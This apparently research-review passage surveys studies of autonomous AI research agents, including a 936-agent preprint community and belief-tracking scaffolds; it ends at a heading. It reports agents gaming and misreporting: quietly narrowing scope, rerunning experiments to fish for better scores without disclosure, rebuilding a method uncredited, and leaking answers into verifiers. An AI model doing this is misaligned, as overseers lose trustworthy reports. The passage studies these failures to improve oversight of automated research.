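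Claude Opus 4.8, the model whose two papers Kirgis and colleagues cleared of misrepresentation, did badly in Lee and colleagues' study. Part of the reason must be that the studies defined misrepresentation differently. Kirgis and colleagues looked for results that an agent had distorted to make its conclusion more attractive, whereas Lee and colleagues counted any contradiction between the paper and the evidence, including careless ones. Lee and colleagues also required a long list of experiments and records, which gave an agent many chances to claim something it had not done. Kirgis and colleagues' main agent was instructed to double-check its helpers' work. Two clean papers are too few to show that a model generally reports its failures honestly.

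Lee and colleagues also read the traces of 64 submissions to see how the agents had gone wrong. They found three kinds of behaviour, often in the same run:

- **Lenient self-verification** (58 of 64): the agent treated a limited check as proof that the work was complete, or accepted a result despite contrary evidence.
- **Insufficient backtracking** (34 of 64): the agent recognised that it had missed a requirement but documented the shortfall or settled for a weaker solution instead of fixing it.
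- **Self-directed scope reduction** (21 of 64): the agent replaced the required work with fewer experiments, an easier comparison or a narrower aim.

They drew the 64 at random from 105 submissions, which is how many seven agents would produce. The sample may therefore leave out the two newest agents, although the paper describes it as covering all nine.

In one run, Claude Fable 5 missed a gap in its experiments because its check was too lenient. The agent planned to test four mathematical functions at two settings, but its code scheduled them at only one. It then wrote a program that checked for missing runs against that schedule rather than the original plan. The program reported that all 41 runs were complete, and the agent relied on that report in later reviews. Four planned experiments never ran, so the agent couldn't see any anomalies they might have produced.

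In one example, GPT-5.6 Sol did not backtrack enough. Its method beat the baseline when trained on 80% of the data but did worse when trained on all of it. After substantial attempts to improve it, the agent acknowledged that the method also missed its efficiency target and did worse on all three new materials. The agent then wrote the paper around these results and checked that its records were complete. As with the caveats in the shadow evaluations, the agent noticed and reported the contrary evidence but went no further.

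It is hard to say when giving up is a mistake. Lee and colleagues object to agents abandoning a stated objective, not to negative findings themselves. But nobody has carried out these follow-ups, so some of the objectives may be unachievable, and giving up on those would be sensible. No human researchers attempted the tasks for comparison.

Papers from longer runs were not better. Lee and colleagues compared submissions by the same agent and found almost no relation between running time and the share of conditions a submission met. Harder problems may take longer and also get lower scores, which could hide a benefit of more time. But the result agrees with Kirgis and colleagues' impression that more days would have produced longer papers with the same central flaws. An agent's response to failure seems to matter more than how long it continues.

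### Dropping a method that works

In most of these cases, nobody knows whether the abandoned idea would have succeeded. The research group Epoch AI ran a test in which the answer was known. It asked agents to invent a training technique that would match the gains from Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a method people had recently discovered, in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which had not seen the SDPO paper, each received 3,000 hours of processor time.

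GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of SDPO's gains after adjusting for its slower training, apparently by copying older methods, and Fable 5 achieved none. Both models then inflated their results by repeating nearly identical training runs and keeping the best scores. If such runs vary by chance with a standard deviation of one point, the best of five will average about 1.2 points above a typical run, even though the method is no better. The traces show that both models knew this. Fable 5 wrote that its reruns were "purely to fish for better checkpoints", and GPT-5.6 Sol's report did not mention its reruns.

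GPT-5.6 Sol had reported a negative result honestly in the shadow evaluation by Kirgis and colleagues. The difference may be due to the agent's goal. Epoch AI's task was to beat a score, which a lucky rerun can raise, while in the shadow evaluation the agent had to satisfy a reviewer who could object to unsupported claims.

System cards, the documents developers publish about a new model's abilities and risks, offer little help on this point. OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 plots performance against the amount of reasoning the model does, but such curves do not show how a model describes a research task it has failed. Kirgis and colleagues also note that OpenAI advertised GPT-5.6 Sol's help in training a smaller model, which it said had saved researchers weeks, but did not mention this help in the 81-page card.

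The newest models have also been tested on other tasks. According to Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, OpenAI reported in November that its agents complete without help 46% of research tasks that last two to four hours. Tasks that short leave little room for project-level backtracking. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that neither model met Epoch AI's standard for its own employees, but the test used Epoch AI's ordinary work rather than open research questions.

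Owen and Bye also describe attempts at the SDPO task by two models that had probably seen the paper in training. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding SDPO, without mentioning where the method came from. Fable 5.1 also began to implement SDPO but gave up after several experiments with negative results.

This is the clearest case of abandoning an idea too early. The method had already worked for its inventors, so the most likely cause of the negative results was a fault in Fable 5.1's code or settings. A researcher could first try to reproduce one of the published results on a small scale. If that also failed, the implementation would probably be at fault, and the negative experiments would provide almost no evidence about SDPO.

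## A community of 936 agents: null results, public corrections and misread faults

When Fable 5.1 gave up on a method that had already worked for other researchers, it had no colleagues who might have told it to check its code. The Agent AlphaXiv experiment gave agents such colleagues. For twelve weeks in 2026, 936 agents run by 35 laboratories posted studies on a shared preprint server (a website for papers that no journal has reviewed), discussed them in chat rooms, and reviewed one another's work. Ahmad, Schmidgall and colleagues, from the company alphaXiv and many universities, reported the results in *A Society of AI Scientists*. Maier (2026) summarises their findings in *A Society of 936 AI Scientists* and concludes that the agents reliably checked numbers against outputs and claims against code, but were much worse at judging what the numbers meant.

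### How the community worked

The experiment began with one laboratory, then grew to five and finally to 35. People set up the hardware, budgets and research topics, and were supposed to leave the coding, debugging and editing to the agents. About two-thirds of the agents ran on Claude models.

The experiment ran from mid-August to November and covered topics from machine learning to solar physics and checks of medical research, according to the Hebrew news report *936 סוכני בינה מלאכותית ניהלו קהילה מדעית משלהם במשך שלושה חודשים* (בליזובסקי, 2026). Each study came with runnable code, raw data, and a record tracing every number in the paper to an experimental result. Maier puts the total at 1.92 million numbers, about 2,050 per study. Most of the experiments trained or examined freely downloadable language models with at most 14 billion parameters, so other agents could check a result by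 running the code.

These records guard against the fault that Chen and colleagues found in *MLR-Bench*, where agents invented results for experiments that had failed. Agents audited the community's headline findings by recomputing them from the saved output, and they reproduced every claim they tested. But such an audit can't show whether the experiment was sound. If the answers to a test leak into a model's input, recomputing the score from the saved output gives the same inflated score.

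### Corrections and unsupported hypotheses

In the first laboratory, 20 of the 62 agents publicly corrected their own claims before publication. They made 32 corrections in total, often within hours of posting a headline result. Maier writes that nobody had required them to do this. The agents that Kirgis and colleagues studied, by contrast, mostly answered criticism with caveats.

The count does not show how often agents corrected claims that needed correction, because the other 42 agents may have had nothing to correct or may not have looked for mistakes. The first laboratory also had a structured process for replicating results, which probably gave its agents more chances to find their own mistakes, so agents elsewhere may have corrected themselves less often.

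The agents also reported many failures. They reported that their main hypothesis was supported in only 22.6% of studies, about 212. The AI Scientist of 2024 described a worse score as an improvement, so agents have become much more willing to report unwelcome results, at least in this setting. Better models may be part of the reason, since Lee and colleagues found more honest reporting in the newest ones. The community also began giving negative results the same credit as positive ones, and agents then cited them just as often.

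The low rate of support, 22.6%, is not in itself a sign of good research, because it includes no breakdown of whether the other hypotheses failed because they were false, because the test was too small, or because the code was broken. Agents also showed little sign of building on one another's surprises. Chains of citations, in which one study cites a second that cites a third, were no deeper than a random baseline would predict. Other agents may therefore have cited a negative result without investigating its cause.

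### "Not significant" read as "no effect"

Of 552 abstracts with null results, 68% treated a non-significant result as proof that no effect existed. A difference is usually called statistically significant if a difference at least that large would occur less than 5% of the time if there were no real effect. When a result doesn't meet this standard, a confidence interval shows which effects are still compatible with the data.

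Suppose, in an invented example, that an agent tests whether a new training method makes a model more accurate. The old model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly, and the new one answers 66 of a different 100. The difference is 6 percentage points. Its standard error, which measures how much the difference would vary by chance if the agent repeated the experiment, is

√(0.60 × 0.40 / 100 + 0.66 × 0.34 / 100) = 0.068, or 6.8 points.

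The 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction:

6 ± 1.96 × 6.8 = 6 ± 13, or from −7 to 19 points.

If the agent repeated the experiment many times, about 95% of the intervals it calculated this way would contain the true difference. This interval includes zero, so the result is not significant. But it also includes an improvement of 19 points, which would be a major success. An agent that writes "the method has no effect" has therefore ruled out an improvement that is consistent with its data.

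To support that conclusion, the agent should first decide on the smallest effect that would matter, say 3 points. It then needs enough data for the whole interval to fall between −3 and 3.

| Questions per model | Old accuracy | New accuracy | 95% interval for the difference | What the agent may conclude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 60% | 66% | −7 to 19 points | The test was too small to tell |
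| 5,000 | 60% | 60.5% | −1.4 to 2.4 points | Any effect is too small to matter |
| 5,000 | 60% | 66% | 4.1 to 7.9 points | The method helps |

The results of the small test and the large test with a 0.5-point difference are both "not significant", but only the large test supports a claim that the method makes no useful difference.

The detector agent in the shadow evaluation made a similar mistake when it drew a general conclusion from a few weak tests. The mistake also counts as inflated success, even though the result is negative, because "there is no effect" is a stronger claim than the data support. A journal that the agents ran flagged some form of overclaiming in about three-quarters of its submissions.

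Equal credit for negative results may have made the problem worse. A small test is easy to run but likely to miss a real effect, and an agent that gets full credit for any null result has little reason to run a larger one. The organisers could test this by giving credit only to null results with narrow intervals. Human researchers often misread non-significant results too, and Maier gives no human rate to compare with the 68%.

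### A rate limit mistaken for a collapse

The agents sometimes mistook a fault in their equipment for a finding. In one case, they plotted thousands of rate-limit errors as a "collapse" of self-improvement. A program gets a rate-limit error instead of an answer when it sends a model more requests than are allowed in a given time.

Accuracy can falsely appear to collapse if the code counts each failed request as a wrong answer. Suppose a model answers 70% of questions correctly, but in a later round the limit blocks 600 of 1,000 requests. The model gets 280 of the remaining 400 right, so its measured accuracy is 28%, although the model has not changed. An agent could catch this by counting the blocked requests separately.

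Goodfire's agents interpreted bugs as breakthroughs, which the company attributed to optimism, but optimism doesn't explain why an agent would accept a collapse as real. A better explanation for both may be that agents accept striking results, good or bad, without checking for artifacts. In a community that gives credit for negative results, a dramatic failure can be as attractive as a dramatic success. This is only one incident, and Maier does not say how common such mistakes were.

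### Referees without access to the code

In the final week, one laboratory founded the Journal of Agent Research, with an agent as editor and a panel of agents as referees. It handled 1,408 reviews for $52.65 in model fees, less than four cents each. The referees read only the text of each paper.

When the panel stopped working because its credits had run out, the editor read the code of three waiting submissions instead. Within 15 minutes, it found a gap between the code and the claim in all three:

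- One submission's verifier, which should have checked answers independently, looked them up in the answer key.
- Another's prompt gave the model the functions that the model was supposed to discover.
- A third's script overwrote failed attempts with the correct answer.

A hundred seconds after the editor posted a warning about other papers, another agent audited its own submission, found that benchmark answers had leaked into it, and withdrew the paper. Without the leak, accuracy fell from 91.7% to 64.6%, and the lower result was not statistically significant. This removes the support for the original claim, though it does not prove that the agent's method is useless. Many of the agents in earlier studies accepted implausibly good results, whereas this one looked for an artifact in a result that favoured it, though only after the warning.

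A comparison of 16 broken drafts with their corrected versions shows how little the text-only referees could tell. They caught the flaw in 11 of the broken drafts, but they raised the same objection to 10 of the corrected ones, because the revisions openly disclosed the limitation. If half of all submissions were broken, the share of broken papers among those that drew the objection would be

11 / (11 + 10) = 52%,

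barely more than the 50% an editor could assume without any review. The editor concluded that such referees "cannot tell a disclosed weakness from a hidden one". Some of the repeated objections may have been fair, since a weakness can matter even when the author admits it. They still don't help an editor find the papers that hide one.

Luo and colleagues' auditor also did better than chance only when it had the logs and code. *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026) likewise concludes that its automated reviewer cannot be trusted on its own. In the agent community, all 21 text-only judge configurations tested failed a sanity check that used papers with scrambled words, so their scores may depend more on a paper's vocabulary than on its argument.

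### 276 criticisms turned into scripts

A guest editor of the journal then tested 276 of the referees' criticisms by turning them into scripts and running these on the data that came with the papers.

| Referee's rating of the criticism | Criticisms tested | Overturned the headline conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Major | 156 | 77 (49%) |
| Minor | 120 | 24 (20%) |

Criticisms the referees rated major were about two and a half times as likely to overturn the conclusion as those they rated minor. But about half of the major criticisms left the conclusion standing, and 24 of the 101 criticisms that did overturn it had been rated minor, so an agent that dealt only with major criticisms would have missed them. The agents in the shadow evaluations also had trouble telling fatal criticisms from minor ones, and they could have settled some of them in this way.

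Writing a criticism as a script turns it into a testable prediction. If a referee suspects that a few unusual examples produced the whole effect, the script removes those examples and recalculates the result. The author and referee can then check whether the effect remains instead of arguing about it. Referees that give poor verdicts can therefore still suggest useful tests.

The results also show why the earlier audits were not enough, even though they reproduced every claim they tested. The audits checked that the numbers followed from the saved output, but not whether those numbers supported the conclusion, which the scripts did check.

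The 101 decisive criticisms may represent fewer than 101 failed papers, because several may concern the same one. The scripts may contain errors, and some criticisms, such as that a question is not worth asking, can't be turned into a script. Maier concludes that finding mistakes works only when the code runs. The three faulty submissions suggest that the code may only need to be available to read, because the editor found their gaps just by reading it.

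### Proposing a null hypothesis and reporting a null result

The community's many negative results seem hard to reconcile with a large study from the University of Chicago. In *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science*, Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that language models very rarely propose a null hypothesis, a claim that there is no effect, relationship or difference.

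The researchers collected 121,640 recent preprints, mostly in biology and medicine. A language model extracted the background, the puzzle and the authors' own hypotheses from each one. Then 26 models proposed hypotheses from the background and puzzle alone. One puzzle was why borrowers who are jointly responsible for a loan repay more reliably than similar borrowers with individual loans. The human hypothesis was that group members monitor and pressure one another.

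According to the paper's abstract, no model spontaneously proposed a null hypothesis. The results section makes a weaker claim, that scientists stated null hypotheses infrequently and every model did so even less often, including two research agents that could search the web.

The finding about null hypotheses comes from a program that sorted hypotheses into null and not null, and does not depend on the ratings of the models' ideas collected in a survey of 6,749 scientists. The program was right 99.5% of the time in tests, but a language model wrote the test examples, and they may be easier to sort than real hypotheses.

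The design may also have widened the gap between models and people. A null hypothesis is an unnatural answer to a puzzle about why something happens, because the puzzle presupposes that it does. The human hypotheses came from finished papers, and an author who already had a null result could have written the hypothesis to match. The models, which include GPT-4o and o3, are also much older than the best models of late 2026.

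Bao and colleagues think the most likely cause is that the published papers models learn from contain few null results. A claim that two things are unrelated is also interesting only if people expected them to be related, so a model has to know what a field expects before it can propose such a claim.

This finding is compatible with the agents' results because proposing a null hypothesis is different from reporting a null result. Suppose an agent proposes that a new method will reduce forgetting in a language model, runs the experiment and reports no reliable difference. Its hypothesis was positive, but its study is among the 77.4% that did not report support for their main hypothesis. A community whose agents proposed only positive hypotheses could still report mostly null results if most of their ideas didn't work. Training may largely determine which hypotheses an agent proposes, while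 credit affects which results it reports.

Human papers give a rough idea of how much the credit might matter. Bao and colleagues applied their program to abstracts published between 2010 and 2025, and found at least one null claim in 26% of those from medicine and 23% of those from social science. If the 552 agent abstracts with null results come from all 936 studies, 59% of the agents' abstracts reported one. The fields and counting methods differ, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

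The share of human abstracts without null claims fell until ChatGPT's release in late 2022, then rose. Bao and colleagues attribute the reversal to AI use. The timing fits, but other changes in the same years could have contributed. They built a simulation in which their measure of a field's knowledge was 0.47 when AI suppressed null results and 0.76 when it did not. The simulation shows how much damage suppression could do, but it isn't evidence that AI suppresses null results, because they built that assumption into it.

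Measuring how credit affects agents would require a second community in which only positive results earned credit. Maier describes no such comparison. The study does include controlled trials of score visibility, in which agents that could see one another's scores clustered around an early leader instead of exploring.

### Rigour scores and shared blind spots

Times Higher Education's *Society of AI scientists’ outputs ‘less novel’ than human work* (2026) reports that the agents' research was more rigorous than human research but introduced far fewer novel concepts. Two Gemini models compared 202 agent studies with matched human preprints, without being told who had written them. On a ten-point scale, they scored the agents about two points higher for experimental rigour and for how well their claims matched the evidence.

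According to Maier, the agents' overall advantage came entirely from the first laboratory, which had a structured replication process. Papers from the other 34 laboratories did not differ significantly from the human ones, though this doesn't prove the two groups were equally good, as the confidence intervals show. How a laboratory organises its checks may therefore matter more than whether its researchers are agents.

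The Gemini judges also read only the text. Their high score for well-matched claims is hard to reconcile with abstracts that present a null result as proof of no effect, and with a journal that found overclaiming in most submissions. The judges may have rewarded cautious wording that they could not check against the code. Human papers may also overclaim even more often than the agents' papers did.

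Many of the agents ran on the same families of models, and Maier reports that they shared blind spots as a result. Torres (2026), in *No. 036*, describes another server for agents, MoltJournal, which draws its review panels from different model families where possible. Torres also mentions a protein-design team that made one agent a separate reviewer. This helped but did not guarantee correct work, because the agents shared assumptions. Mixing model families may help less than hoped, since Bisht and colleagues found that models from different companies propose similar hypotheses.

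People chose the research topics, so the study can't show whether agents would pursue an anomaly that led them away from their assignment. Outsiders can check much of the rest, because the public archive contains the manuscripts, code, data, reviews and chat logs. Neither Maier nor Torres lists the agents' full traces among the released material. The chat logs and papers record the 32 corrections agents made in public, but without the traces, outsiders can't tell how many contrary results the agents passed over before posting anything.

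## Systems built to record beliefs and look for surprises

An agent's papers and chat messages rarely show how strongly it believed a hypothesis before the experiment, so readers have to guess which results surprised it. Some newer systems have the agent state its belief as a probability before each test (the prior) and after it (the posterior).

AutoDiscovery, from the non-profit Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), also uses these figures as a reward, which steers the agent towards results that change its beliefs. The agent therefore has less reason to explain away a contrary result than most agents in the earlier studies, which had a hypothesis to defend or a score to beat.

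### From a dataset to the next hypothesis

Majumder and Agarwal (2025), in *AutoDS*, announced the system under its research name, short for Autonomous Discovery via Surprisal. It receives a dataset but no research question. Agarwal, Majumder and colleagues (2025), in *AutoDiscovery*, describe a loop with six steps:

1. A language model proposes an experiment and a hypothesis that predicts its result.
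2. Before any analysis, the software asks the model 30 times whether the hypothesis is true. The share of "true" answers gives the prior.
3. The model, in several separate roles, writes the analysis code, runs it, fixes errors, and reviews whether the analysis followed the plan.
4. The software shows the model the result and asks the same question another 30 times.
5. It scores the change in belief.
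6. A tree search chooses which earlier hypothesis to build on next.

In the tree, each new hypothesis branches off from an older one. The search gives every branch the score

(surprises / *n*) + *C* √(2 ln *N* / *n*),

where *n* is the number of hypotheses tested in the branch, *N* is the number tested in the larger branch it belongs to, and *C* sets how much the search favours neglected branches. Suppose *N* is 20 and *C* is 1. A branch with four surprises in ten tests scores 0.40 + 0.77 = 1.17, while a branch with no surprises in two tests scores 0 + 1.73. The search goes to the second branch, because two tests are too few to write it off.

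### Measuring a surprise

Bayesian surprise is the Kullback-Leibler divergence of the posterior from the prior. For a yes-or-no hypothesis with prior *p* and posterior *q*, it is

*q* ln(*q* / *p*) + (1 − *q*) ln((1 − *q*) / (1 − *p*)).

The unit is the nat, because the formula uses natural logarithms. If belief falls from 0.9 to 0.2, the surprise is

0.2 ln(0.2 / 0.9) + 0.8 ln(0.8 / 0.1) = −0.30 + 1.66 = 1.36 nats.

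If belief rises from 0.5 to 0.6, it is only

0.6 ln(0.6 / 0.5) + 0.4 ln(0.4 / 0.5) = 0.11 − 0.09 = 0.02 nats.

The first shift scores nearly 70 times as much as the second. The 2025 system was cruder than this. It calculated the mean belief from counts of answers, adding one imaginary "true" and one imaginary "false", and it pooled the answers from before and after the experiment to get the posterior. The search then earned a reward of 1 if the mean belief crossed 0.5 and 0 otherwise. The same two cases come out as follows:

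| "True" answers before | "True" answers after | Mean belief before | Mean belief after | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 27 of 30 | 6 of 30 | 0.875 | 0.548 | 0 |
| 15 of 30 | 18 of 30 | 0.500 | 0.548 | 1 |

The large change gets no reward because the 27 earlier answers keep the mean above 0.5. The small one gets the full reward because the formula also rewards any move away from a starting belief of exactly 0.5. In February 2026, Agarwal and colleagues replaced this reward with one that grows with the change in mean belief. The new reward correctly ranks the large change, 0.33, above the small one, 0.05.

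The answers are pooled because the model's later answers otherwise didn't reflect its prior belief. GPT-4o's belief in the hypothesis "Health is a strong predictor of lifespan" was 0.96. After it read 25 facts for the hypothesis and 25 against, its belief fell to 0.51, about what it would be with no prior view. Pooling raised this to 0.74. But pooling treats repeated readings of one opinion as observations of the world. The result also carries the weight of 30 answers whether the dataset covers 80 people or 80,000, unless the user changes that weight by hand.

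### Surprising to whom?

Agarwal and colleagues ran AutoDiscovery on 21 datasets from biology, economics, finance and behavioural science, with 500 hypotheses for each. It found 5–29% more surprises than other search methods given the same reward, and it did best on 17 of the 21 datasets. When they replaced GPT-4o with o4-mini, a reasoning model, AutoDiscovery did no better than a simpler search that always expands the most successful branch.

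These figures count surprises to the model. To find out whether people were surprised too, the researchers recruited raters with advanced degrees through an online platform and had three of them judge each hypothesis. The raters found 67% of AutoDiscovery's surprises surprising. The figure was 11% when the search rewarded hypotheses that the model labelled surprising, so measuring changes in the model's beliefs predicted human surprise far better than using its direct judgments of surprise. The paper calls the raters domain experts, but their degrees were in mathematics, computing, engineering and the natural sciences, and some of the data came from economics and behavioural science. Among raters who knew the subject well, AutoDiscovery's figure was 62%.

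Checking a finding takes longer than rating it. At the University of Washington, ten student teams spent several weeks on AutoDiscovery's output. Ai2's *Teaching future scientists to interrogate AI tools for scientific discovery* describes four of the projects:

| Data | What AutoDiscovery proposed | What the students concluded |
|---|---|---|
| Ageing of lithium batteries | Routine tests of a battery's health may speed up its ageing | A correlation that needs a controlled experiment |
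| Six million polymer simulations | An exception to a decades-old rule about estimating an atom's charge | An open question, with no published explanation |
| Proteins that respond to light | A light-sensitive segment works when a few strong contacts hold it in place | True of every design they had tested, and in line with a long-established principle |
| 24,000 simulated nuclear reactor configurations | Hypotheses of which about half were illogical | Nothing worth pursuing |

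The reactor team blamed the simulated data, because AutoDiscovery judges surprise against expectations about the real world. That can't be the whole explanation, since the polymer data were simulated too. AutoDiscovery produced about 15 possible leads from measurements taken in real reactor experiments.

The protein finding was useful to the students, but the principle behind it was already known. A shift in the model's belief may reflect only a gap in the model's knowledge. Ai2's *Introducing AutoDiscovery* (2026) describes a breast cancer example in which the system found that mutations in the gene TP53 were rarer than expected among patients with mutations in PIK3CA, and its belief rose from 0.50 to 0.82. Oncologists found the result striking. But a prior of 0.50 means the model rated the hypothesis as equally likely to be true or false, so the increase does not show that the result contradicted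 anything the field believed. The pattern could also arise if the two mutations were common in different subtypes of the disease, which a follow-up would have to rule out.

Another breast cancer result did go against the field's expectations. Doctors have long thought that invasive lobular carcinoma, which accounts for roughly 15% of US breast cancers, is unlikely to respond to immunotherapy. AutoDiscovery found more immune activity in these tumours than expected. According to Ai2 (2026), researchers found the same pattern in an independent group of patients and then confirmed it in the laboratory. Ai2 (2026) adds in a newsletter that they saw T-cells, a type of immune cell, around the tumours. This is a complete follow-up of an anomaly, although people decided to pursue it and did the laboratory work. Whether these patients would benefit from immunotherapy remains untested.

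### Bugs, noise and old news

A bug can change a belief as much as a discovery can. Agarwal and colleagues checked 175 experiments on one dataset and judged 98% of them faithfully implemented. The checkers were authors of the paper and worked from the plan, the analysis and a review summary, which might not reveal a coding error. They also sampled from all the experiments, while bugs should be more common among the surprising ones. Suppose that 2% of experiments have a bug that always produces a surprise, and 20% of the sound experiments are surprising. Bugs then account for

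0.02 / (0.02 + 0.98 × 0.20) = 9%

of the surprises. The belief score can't separate these from real findings, and the search will favour their branches.

Noise is a related danger. Amayuelas, Piękos and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling Is Not Curiosity*, describe the "noisy TV problem" from research on artificial curiosity. An agent that earns a reward for every failed prediction can get stuck watching random static, because it will never learn to predict the static. AutoDiscovery is less vulnerable to this, since its model doesn't change its belief in a hypothesis when it recognises a result as noise. Chance patterns are harder to recognise. If 500 hypotheses were all false and each had a 5% chance of passing its statistical test, about 25 would pass.

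Chance can also hide an effect. AutoDiscovery's surprises were more often hypotheses that the model had believed and the data did not support. Some of these may be null results from small samples. One example regression in Agarwal and colleagues' paper covers only 80 brain donors. If the model answers "false" after such a result, it makes the same mistake as the agents that read "not significant" as "no effect".

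Finally, AutoDiscovery can count the same discovery as a surprise more than once, because it takes each prior from the model's training and ignores what the search has already found. For example, after finding that larger fish evolve faster in one river system, it may count the same finding in a neighbouring river system as a second surprise. *Evidence-Informed LLM Beliefs for Continual Scientific Discovery* (Agarwal, Adamson and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect by showing the model the 25 most similar earlier findings before eliciting its prior. The number of surprises fell by a net 37.5%, as 53.5% of the original surprises disappeared and new ones equal to 16% of the original number appeared. Human experts judged that earlier findings were informative about 13 of 44 surprises in neuroscience and 8 of 32 in social science.

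Rewarding the search only for surprises that survived this check barely changed how many it found. To find more, the researchers had to change how the search picks hypotheses. They discarded duplicates and candidates that earlier findings implied, and favoured candidates unlike anything tested before. The new search found about 31% more surprises that survived the check. The researchers warn that this method may also suppress hypotheses worth testing again, which is a problem if the first result was an artifact.

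### Beliefs that only evidence can move

The Hypothesis Evolution Protocol, published in July 2026, is the scaffold in *Toward Auditable AI Scientists*. It ties every change of belief to a piece of evidence so that a person can check the agent's reasoning afterwards, but it does not reward surprise.

A registry stores each hypothesis with the agent's current degree of belief in it, the hypotheses it grew out of, and a log that the agent can add to but not edit. When the agent attaches a result, it records whether the result supports or refutes the hypothesis, states its new degree of belief, and gives a reason. If the result comes from a calculation, the agent must also certify that the method and the result are sound. If it doesn't, the registry records the result but leaves the degree of belief unchanged. The agent can declare a hypothesis supported only if its degree of belief is at least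 0.8, and refuted only if it is at most 0.2. It can also shelve a hypothesis, but must give a reason.

The log makes some failures easy to see. In one run, GPT-4.1 proposed three hypotheses and ran calculations but never attached a result to any of them, which is evidence non-uptake. The agent can still explain away unwelcome results, because it both holds the belief and decides which evidence is sound enough to count, so it could decline to certify them. An auditor could look for this by comparing how often the agent certifies supporting and refuting evidence. The paper suggests automatic checks or an independent auditing agent.

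The ordinary planning agent in the same study never recorded a change of belief. From this, the paper concludes that planning alone did not produce explicit revision, which would need dedicated support such as prompts about beliefs. The agent may still have revised its beliefs without recording the change.

### Every confident hypothesis survived

Across three materials-science tasks, evidence overturned some of the agent's first guesses, both for and against a hypothesis. But every hypothesis with a prior above 0.7 ended as supported. According to the paper, the agent may have given high priors only to hypotheses that deserved them, or it may not have tested those hypotheses severely enough to overturn them.

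Good judgment alone would not normally produce a perfect record. If an agent's beliefs are accurate, one in five of the hypotheses it rates at 0.8 should turn out false. The chance that ten independent hypotheses of this kind are all true is

0.8¹⁰ = 11%.

However, these hypotheses were not independent. The average prior was 0.35 for hypotheses the agent proposed from scratch, 0.70 for refinements of earlier ones, and 0.81 for mergers of several. So many of the confident hypotheses built on claims that had already passed a test, which favours the first reading. But a typical merged hypothesis also starts above the 0.8 threshold for support, so it can count as supported as long as new evidence doesn't lower its probability. If the agent then attaches results that the parent hypotheses already relied on, it counts the same evidence twice.

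The final rule in each task faced a harder test because it predicted the structures of compounds the agent had not examined when it formed the rule. To find out whether the other tests were too easy, researchers could give the agent plausible but false hypotheses with high priors, or have a second agent design the tests without seeing the priors. If confident hypotheses then began to fail, the second reading would be right.

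### Whether stated beliefs guide the agent

Both systems depend on the probabilities a model gives when asked what it believes, and these can be inconsistent. For example, a model might give a 0.6 chance that a drug works and a 0.5 chance that it doesn't, which add up to more than 1. Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, tested for this kind of inconsistency in forecasts. When they asked for related probabilities in separate chats, most sets of answers were inconsistent for almost every model and rule they tested. Within a single chat, the rate fell to 10% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and to one case in 30 for Gemma 4 31B. A system that asks for each belief separately may therefore record some changes caused by the way it asks rather than by the evidence.

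Filbry and colleagues also tested whether models update their beliefs correctly. The models had to identify an invented protein from a series of experiments, given the exact probability of each result for each candidate. They updated poorly unless they used extended reasoning, which brought them close to the correct answer. In a harder version that required simulation, models without a code tool recognised that they needed one, then made up simulation results. With a code tool, Gemini 2.5 Pro nearly matched ideal updating.

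The researchers suggest that current models may no longer need strict scaffolds for updating beliefs, though they still favour keeping an explicit record. But their test gave the models each hypothesis's predictions, and the models that Gogleva and colleagues tested failed when they had to work those out themselves.

EpiCompass, the scaffold in *Steering Automated Scientific Discovery via Audited Epistemic Exploration*, takes over part of that step. The agent writes each hypothesis as a program, and the scaffold reruns the program on every experiment so far to check which results conflict with the hypothesis. The agent then divides its belief among the hypotheses and sees a summary before proposing new ones. On NewtonBench, the share of runs in which the agent recognised conflicting evidence but kept its belief fell from 15.7% to 9.5%.

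Even if an agent's numerical beliefs are consistent and accurate, it could write them down and then ignore them. The EpiCompass paper tested this by removing the belief step and leaving the rest of the scaffold in place. Accuracy fell from 79.0% to 67.9% on a set of enzyme problems and from 60.9% to 57.7% on NewtonBench, so the stated beliefs had some influence on the answers. On NewtonBench's simplest tasks, however, accuracy rose slightly without the belief step. These results come from one small model, Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite. A more direct test would alter a recorded belief partway through a run and check whether the agent chooses a different experiment.

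## Deciding when an anomaly may change the theory: PiEvo and TRIAGE

A system that records an agent's beliefs still needs a rule for when a surprising result may change them. *Principle-Evolvable Scientific Discovery via Uncertainty Minimization* (Pu, Lin and Chen, 2026) describes PiEvo, an agent with a permissive rule. PiEvo keeps a list of general principles and proposes a new one whenever a result differs enough from what it expected. TRIAGE-PiEvo, an extension published in October 2026, lets a surprising result guide the next experiment quickly but requires independent evidence before that result can change a principle.

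### From principles to experiments

In PiEvo, a principle is a general claim about a mechanism, and a hypothesis is one specific design to test. One of its tasks is to find a gold nanohelix, a microscopic coil, that responds as differently as possible to left- and right-handed light. A principle might state that tight coils with many turns work best because of a certain resonance. A hypothesis gives the exact dimensions of one coil. The agent works in a cycle of four steps:

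1. The software takes the principle it currently rates most probable and checks how well it accounts for the results so far. If a result departs too far from the prediction, a language model proposes a new principle to explain it.
2. The software recalculates the probability of every principle, old and new, from all the results.
3. The language model proposes several designs, and the software chooses one.
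4. The agent tests the design and adds the result to the record.

In the third step, the software chooses the design with the lowest value of

(expected shortfall)² / expected information,

where the shortfall is how far the design should fall below the best possible result, and the information is how much the test should reveal about which principle is right. Suppose one design has a shortfall of 0.1 and would yield 0.01 units of information, and another has a shortfall of 0.3 and would yield 0.3 units. The ratios are 1.0 and 0.3, so the agent tests the design that looks worse but teaches it more.

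PiEvo gives each principle its own statistical model, which predicts a result and gives an uncertainty. The software converts the texts of the principle and the design into lists of numbers, measures how similar they are, and learns how results vary with that similarity. It doesn't derive predictions from the physics in the principle. In one long run the predictions fitted the results well, explaining 82% of the variance. But PiEvo treats a departure from the model's predictions as an anomaly, so it can flag a result that doesn't contradict the principle and miss one that does.

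### Better designs and a doubtful principle

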